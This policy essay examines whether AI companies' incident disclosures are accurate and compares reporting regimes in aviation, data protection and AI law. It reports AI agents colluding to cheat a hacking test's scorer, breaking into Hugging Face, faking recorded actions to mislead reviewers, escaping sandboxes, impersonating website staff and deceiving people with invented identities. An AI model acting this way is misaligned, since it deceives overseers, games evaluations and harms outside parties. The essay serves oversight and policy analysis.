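The test that critics apply to Anthropic fits Huang at least as well. He wants governments to deal with "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm, and not to hurry to write rules for AI. His company benefits from that policy because it sells the chips that AI companies buy when they expand quickly. He offers his reassurance and argues for the policy in the same interviews, so the link between them is plain. He would very probably have said "0%" whether the true figure was zero or 5%, so his statement is almost no evidence either way.

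Some of what Jensen Huang says goes against his interests. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026) reports his view that such labs should shut down, and AI labs are among his best customers. The remark carries less weight because he didn't name a lab, and as long as he believes that labs can contain their models, he isn't calling for any of them to close.

Eight days after CBS broadcast the interview, Nvidia launched a safety platform for AI agents. Its OpenShell component restricts the files, networks and passwords that an agent can reach. Its Sentry component, which runs on Nvidia's own processors, monitors the agent from outside and can stop it within milliseconds. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach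 if laboratories had been using it.

Huang can reject talk of extinction and sell protection against break-ins without contradicting himself, because he distinguishes hypothetical harms from actual ones. But Nvidia used a frightening incident to advertise a product, which is what critics accuse AI companies of doing when they call disclosures hype. The incident was still real, and the product may work. Boitano's claim needs to be checked like any claim in a system card, in this case by letting outsiders rerun the escape with the platform switched on.

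## Independent checks on what companies reported

Outsiders could test Boitano's claim by rerunning the escape, but they can seldom rerun the events in an incident report, because those took place on the company's own machines. They have to wait until the company opens its records or someone else is found to have kept some. By December 2026 outsiders had obtained such records only a few times, and the company often had a say in what they could ask, see and publish.

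### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the hacking test itself encouraged them.

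The investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company ran its own inquiry and whether its report was accurate. It also excluded whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question the Nightingale Collective answered nine days later by publishing its findings on the German wiki.

OpenAI was generous within those limits. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

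Three people had six days to review 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In at least one case, an AI reader didn't say explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously, and a second AI, asked to review the passage, suggested that the first had been too harsh on the agent. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, because agents had faked some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of them. METR saw only small tests of this technique but couldn't rule out that it had missed better fakes.

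The investigation answered John Schulman's question about whether a top-level agent had known of the hacking. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation had met on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group to cheat. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) still described the attack a day later as an attempt to get the answers.

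Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct code for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code they had got by cheating. They broke into another company to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. OpenAI let METR publish this finding even though it reflects poorly on the agents' judgement.

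OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers if the redactions mattered. METR reported that none did, apart from those it marked in the text. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

Readers could easily assume that the independent check covered more than it did. OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts match, so three sources support the date. OpenAI also told METR that a model first gained administrator control of the internal server on 26 June. Both dates appear in the same footnote, but confirming the earlier one was out of scope, so only OpenAI's statement supports it.

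The investigation did not determine whether OpenAI had overstated or understated the incident. The main correction came from OpenAI's own August report, which revealed that its staff had missed signs of trouble since May. The involvement of outsiders may have encouraged OpenAI to be candid, but the documents can't show that it did.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also names a security company, CrowdStrike, among the advisers OpenAI engaged "to validate key findings". Those findings could include the list of affected accounts, which would be valuable to have checked, or only the route the agents took through Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face had already described. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, so its validation is better evidence that OpenAI investigated competently than that OpenAI told the public everything.

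### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic, where it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, not investigating an incident. The question matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance too quickly for anyone to oversee.

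Anthropic invited METR in and could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as training and staffing data, and held about fifteen interviews. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

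Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a working method for speeding up AI research would be very valuable to a rival. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

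The remaining evidence is mostly about benchmarks. METR's main analysis gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A sceptic relying only on public evidence could reasonably believe that the speed-up was modest. METR's conclusion also draws on evidence that isn't public, so accepting it means trusting METR's judgement. METR itself thought readers had to do this "much more than would be ideal".

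There are some grounds for that trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. METR also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth accepting them, and he suggested that Congress demand the full version.

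### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

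The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but Anthropic left out its own doubts about the figure. The estimate of 1.97 differs from 2 by 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so it made little sense to present the company as being on one side of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hype doesn't easily explain Anthropic's lower assessment, because a company about to sell shares could have boasted that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and Anthropic published a less impressive claim. A company does have a reason to err on the low side when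 a higher number would cross one of its own warning thresholds. But Anthropic gave METR the private text that exposed the difference, which counts against a cover-up.

Only someone with both versions could have found the omission. The public text was clear and consistent, so a careful outsider would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before, with mixed results. In March, METR (2026) found that a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample and the wording of the questions made the survey almost useless as evidence about overall risk.

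### Four papers on lattices

Anthropic's cryptography results were much easier for outsiders to check. On 30 November it published four papers on an internal Claude model's findings about lattice problems, which underlie much post-quantum encryption. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic published the arguments along with machine-checked proofs, so mathematicians can verify the theorems without relying on the company.

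However, a bank can't tell from a proof whether it should worry. The attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows far more slowly, as the problem gets larger, than cryptographers had hoped. But it works only on certain structured lattices, and a theorem about how running time grows doesn't show how much computation it takes to break a key of the size people use, so readers needed specialists to assess that. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the current US standards, and advised organisations to continue moving to them. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

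The panel's verdict doesn't mean Anthropic exaggerated, because a mathematical result can be important without breaking anything in use. The verdict may also change, since the panel called its assessment "initial" and expects the attack to improve.

### Two reports on one incident

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, but the site had none. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that they looked for hidden pages, tried to trick the site's database into running their commands, and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

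Both organisations published reports on the same day in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events and states that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely argues that each organisation stayed honest because it knew the other would publish.

This is close to what disclosure theory recommends. A website's owner can see what reached its server, and a tester can see what it told the agents and how they reasoned. If Trajectory had left out an event in Epoch's logs, Epoch could have said so, and neither needed the other's permission to publish.

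The two organisations published on the same day, which suggests that they had talked to each other and could have agreed on a story that suited them both. Trajectory's account doesn't read like that, since it includes two embarrassing details, an instruction never to give up and an absent manager. Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Both were also small, and a company with billions at stake might find it harder to accept that the other party will publish whatever it likes.

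The incident shows that assessors have accidents too. In August the UK's AI Security Institute had to report that agents in its own tests had invented human identities and used them to deceive people, as Moody recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). An assessor whose agents have just caused an incident on someone else's website is also an interested party.

### Statements that investors can sue over

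Anthropic spent the autumn preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a description of its business with the US securities regulator. Investors can sue if such a filing contains a false statement or an omission that makes it misleading. A claim is therefore more credible in a filing than in a blog post, although how much more depends on the kind of claim.

Liability works well against boasting. In October, Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. If the true figure had been 50%, investors who bought shares because of the reported one would have had grounds to sue. Liability does less to stop true figures from giving the wrong impression. In a September post, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its research and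 development work in August. Someone who saw only the 90% figure could easily think that people had almost stopped doing research there.

The incentive is reversed for warnings. A company is much more likely to be sued over a risk it left out than over one it disclosed that never happened, so its lawyers will tend to include every danger they can think of. A frightening paragraph in a filing is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

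On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, so the threshold applies either way. But an expectation is harder to prove false in court than an observation, and this wording also avoids contradicting the August report. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy showed that the company had already crossed the threshold.

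### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

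Both accounts could be largely accurate. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside assessor can still pass on information the company had forbidden them to share. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who have annoyed it. Without more evidence, outsiders have to choose between two interested parties. The messages to METR would help settle the matter, as would evidence of how OpenAI treats similar breaches by staff who don't work on safety.

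Even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, they could make future assessments worse. An outside assessor who visits for a few days doesn't know which datasets exist or which numbers look odd, and relies on employees to point them out. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff now consult a lawyer before answering an assessor's question, the assessor will learn less and may not realize it.

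### What the assessors depend on

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use. METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in its six days there. Credits used to read OpenAI's transcripts only pay for the investigation, so they are hardly a bribe. Free tokens benefit METR more when it uses them for its own research and engineering, as it says it does.

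Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's standard that evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting the financial part than the operational part. With enough donations, it could pay for the tokens it now gets free, but only OpenAI can let METR's staff work inside OpenAI.

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR says these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Any bias in the report is therefore much more likely to be in its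 wording and emphasis than in its counts of agents and messages.

METR's record suggests that its dependence on AI companies has not stopped it from criticising them. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, received deeper access from Anthropic in August, and then criticised the August report too. This is better evidence of independence than any policy on payments. But most of it concerns one company, which may be unusually tolerant of criticism, and we can't tell from it whether METR softened or dropped other criticisms.

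METR has also asked for more than companies have given it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model or analyse its training data.

Some investigators avoid the problem by not asking companies for access. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that AI agents have left on the public internet, so no company can redact its work or deny it further access. But these traces often show little about who was responsible. In one October post, a volunteer described what looked like agents searching five archives of historical newspapers, and listed both the model and its operator as unknown. METR, by contrast, could see how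 the agents it investigated reasoned because OpenAI allowed it to.

### Which way the errors ran

| Check | Scope | What outsiders could use | Control over publication | Error in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Dates set by OpenAI, seven agreed questions | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact, and METR could say so | Not examined; OpenAI's later report showed that its July post had flattered its monitoring |
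| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic | METR's own methods | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | See next row |
| METR on Anthropic's August risk report | One section | Public and private versions | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so | Acceleration understated |
| Cryptographers on Anthropic's lattice results | Effect on current standards | Papers and machine-checked proofs | The panel issued its own assessment | None found |
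| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Each side's own choice | Each side's own records | Neither needed the other's permission | None reported |

The errors that came to light in companies' accounts of their own conduct or warning lines made things sound better than they were. OpenAI's July post overstated how well its monitoring had worked, its email to Services Australia made a break-in sound like a tip about a flaw, and Anthropic's August report left out the company's doubts. Errors about what a model could do sometimes exaggerated its abilities. Outside security firms confirmed fewer serious flaws than Mythos Preview had reported, and Anthropic's espionage report at first overstated the speed of the attacks. None of these checks found that a company had invented an incident.

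Three errors, all reassuring, are a small sample. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three would all point the same way a quarter of the time. All three came from the two companies that have let outsiders look most closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered Google and Meta, but it assessed the danger of agents going rogue inside the companies, not whether the companies had described past incidents accurately.

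There have been many more incidents than the table lists. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Of the cases in the table, only the Hugging Face attack had outsiders read a developer's internal records of the incident, and they had six days to do it.

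## Reporting systems in other industries and in AI law

A US airline can't choose what investigators ask about its crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that doesn't regulate or promote airlines, takes charge of the wreckage and publishes its view of the probable cause. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Airlines and manufacturers still have some influence, because they lend the board engineers who know the aircraft. *Safety in the Skies* (RAND, 1999) warned that these companies also expect to be sued over the crash. But they don't decide which dates the board examines or what it publishes, whereas OpenAI partly decided both for METR.

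### Reports to someone who can't punish

Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

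The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over receiving the reports. Under NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a signed account. NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender. They also alert the FAA to urgent hazards and add many of the anonymous accounts to a public database.

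The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It can still find a pilot at fault if it learns of a violation some other way. But it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot had a clean record for five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days.

Legal protection can make confessing worthwhile even when exposure is less likely. In the earlier example, confessing was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was above 60%. If legal protection cut the penalty for confessing from 6 units to 1, that threshold would fall to 10%.

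NASA has received about two million reports, but that total doesn't show how much protecting the people who report matters. Denmark provides a better test. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and also made reporting compulsory. The air traffic service says reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of that rise presumably came from controllers reporting more of the incidents that occurred, although Denmark made too many changes at once to show which of them worked. A steep rise in AI incident reports could likewise come from better reporting.

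Collecting reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data on earlier close calls there. Investigators then found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

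*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near misses as incidents, as aviation does. Some other features of aviation reporting, such as anonymity, would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots could have flown a given approach, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so removing OpenAI's name from a report about Medicare would have hidden very little. Aviation also protects individuals, who can report without their employer's permission. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a researcher writing to a neutral agency, not a company publishing a post.

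### Deadlines for data breaches

EU data protection law requires an organisation to notify the national regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation can supply details in stages, and must explain any delay in notifying. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. US securities rules require a listed company to publish a description of a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay, but it still has some leeway over when the four days begin.

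For AI companies, starting the reporting deadline when the company learns of an incident would matter more than the exact number of hours allowed. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in about four weeks before telling Australia, so it would have missed a 72-hour deadline by more than three weeks.

The European deadline increased reporting. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received 3,311 breach reports in the year before the rule and 13,840 in the year after. But only about 17.5% of the cases it then closed required any action from the organisation, and the regulator complained of over-reporting. US companies also over-reported at first. Some used the new securities form for attacks they hadn't judged material, until an official asked them in May 2024 to file those elsewhere.

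Disclosure laws seem to help the public modestly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that US state laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that companies' shares fell by about 3.6% in the month when an attack they had withheld came to light, compared with 0.7% for attacks they had disclosed themselves. This suggests that companies hid the worse attacks, although investors may also have been punishing the concealment. The study predates the four-day rule, so it can't show whether the rule reduced underreporting.

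These reporting systems mostly made it less necessary to trust companies, either by giving the facts to someone other than the company or by making it risky for companies not to report. None of this shows that people came to trust the companies that reported.

### What AI law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

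The law counts four kinds of event as critical. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury. The second is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. The fourth requires no actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

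The report can be very short. It must include a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain it through a records request. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor, but the information in it will be anonymous and combined.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that play it down, so in principle the state could penalise hype. But it applies only to statements about disasters on the scale the law defines, and it exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

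The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

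Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

New York had no such duty in force at the end of 2026. Its RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the beginning of 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, Fischer and Presta report. Both laws use essentially California's definition, so companies will have to report sooner but not more often. In 2025, New York's bill was broader and covered incidents with only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

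| | California | EU | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force at the end of 2026 | Yes | Yes; enforcement powers since 2 August | No |
| Threshold | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by models | "Serious incident", with disputed coverage of hacking | Essentially California's |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
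| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State authorities |
| Public information | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | No automatic publication | Depends on each state's rules |

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

A California official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only category that could still have applied was the one for deception.

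California's AI law excludes deception only in a test designed to produce deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it gives the type of test as one reason the incident fell outside the law. Arnold and Llerena (2026) made the same point about the exclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They also thought that the incident arguably involved deception, but that it probably didn't meet the law's standard for catastrophic risk because it had caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

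On 26 August, 16 days after Snow gave his answer, METR reported that agents had faked some of their recorded actions, which made the evidence of deception much stronger. The law's list of catastrophic dangers also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both had happened, though on a much smaller scale than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A state lawyer could now reasonably argue that the incident was reportable, but "materially increased catastrophic risk" remains hard to prove.

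Snow's answer was about a legal definition, so it neither shows that OpenAI exaggerated nor rules out that it concealed something. Mission Local quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A compulsory report to the state could have contained less information than OpenAI's voluntary post, and the public would not have seen that report.

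OpenAI notified the EU, but whether it had to is disputed, because stolen credentials and a breached database don't obviously amount to serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

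The EU's main advantage was that it could request more information. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Lawyers object that the Act exempts research, which might exclude a company's own testing. If they are right, the Act could fail to cover much of what went wrong in 2026.

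OpenAI's other incidents show how much a vague reporting threshold leaves to the company's judgment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online store of software packages. Independent researchers had revealed that the agents targeted it in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

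Euractiv also said that OpenAI had not reported the German wiki episode. This seems to conflict with the Commission's earlier statement, in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026), that it had received an incident report from the company. If that report was the one about Hugging Face, the accounts are consistent, and OpenAI kept the wiki episode from its regulator as well as the public.

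### Washington demands disclosure

No federal law clearly required AI companies to report safety incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic told the White House about its models' visa applications and other misbehaviour, the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must disclose incidents "immediately" and repair the harm. The announcement didn't define an incident. The force's leaders called these requirements "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement didn't specify a clear penalty.

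The task force held its first official meeting six days later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. The 120 days run until mid-February 2027, so at the end of 2026 the duty to report was still mainly a threat.

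The federal practices published the next day were much more precise but voluntary. According to Hoefer, they define control incidents and near misses, and call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a company restarts the system. A company could follow all of these practices without publishing anything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had the power to compel answers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Internal emails could show who knew what in May, a question METR had agreed not to investigate. The FTC also polices deceptive claims, so it could in principle pursue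 a company that exaggerated a danger as well as one that hid it.

These measures recreate the problem that made pilots distrust the FAA. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, also helps lead the task force. When Anthropic disclosed unprocessed applications, the task force called the applications "fraudulent". Companies may respond by reporting faster, or by looking less carefully for incidents they would have to report.

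### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes seven changes to the state and EU systems. Most of them would give people less reason to read incident disclosures as cover-ups.

GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have qualified under such a rule. Companies would find it harder to justify silence by saying that no harm occurred or that the event was research. Regular reports of minor incidents would also make disclosures look less like hype, because readers could see how often a model had only made a mistake such as filling in the wrong form. If the law set deadlines for reports, companies would have less freedom to time them for a product launch or a vote in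 Congress, so disclosures would also look less like lobbying.

Independent investigation of serious cases would do the most to counter both hype and cover-ups. An investigator with access to the records could find that a model had more help than the company admitted, or that staff had ignored warnings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a separate agency to do this work. METR's six days at OpenAI, which required the company's invitation, are a poor substitute for an agency that could investigate without one.

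Some victims may still not know whose agents entered their systems. More reliable ways to trace agents would mainly weaken the suspicion of a cover-up, because companies would have to expect exposure. Victims could also contradict an inflated account. Rules on which data companies must preserve would serve a similar purpose, because investigators can't check deleted logs.

GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. This would remove one of the better excuses for delay and so weaken suspicions of a cover-up. But it could also make disclosures look more like lobbying, because a company that describes a frightening incident and then asks for protection from lawsuits has an obvious interest in the policy, even when the policy is sound.

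The remaining recommendation is that companies plan repairs, that someone check whether the companies make those repairs, and that the whole industry receive the lessons. Advertisements don't normally include plans to fix problems, so this would make a disclosure look a little less like hype. Sharing lessons with rivals also makes a disclosure less useful for gaining an advantage over them. But none of the seven recommendations would stop a company from using a true report to argue for a law that suits it.

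### Objections to compulsory reporting

Officials might receive more reports than they can handle. If the episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September had produced 20,000 reports, spending two hours on each would have taken officials 40,000 hours, or more than 20 people working for a year. Britain's experience with data breaches suggests that most reports would need no action. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing more time to report most incidents and accepting anonymous, combined reports for some. That seems sensible, provided officials can ask for the details behind a combined report.

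Candid reports can also help people sue. According to act legal, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs protection for participating companies with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. Without the penalties, a company could disclose a small part of an incident and claim immunity for the rest. Aviation avoids some of this problem by excluding accidents and crimes from protection and by protecting only the report, not other records of the event.

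The White House may be moving in this direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that disclose critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so this is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Publishing full incident reports would create security risks, since a detailed account of how an agent entered a government portal would also show others how to break in. California cited public safety when it exempted incident reports from its records law. Public safety justifies withholding technical details until the system's owner has fixed the flaw, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold dates, which rarely help an attacker and are often what readers most need to judge a company's candour.

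The existing rules also suit the largest companies better than critics would like. California's lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large ones and are capped at $1 million per violation. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

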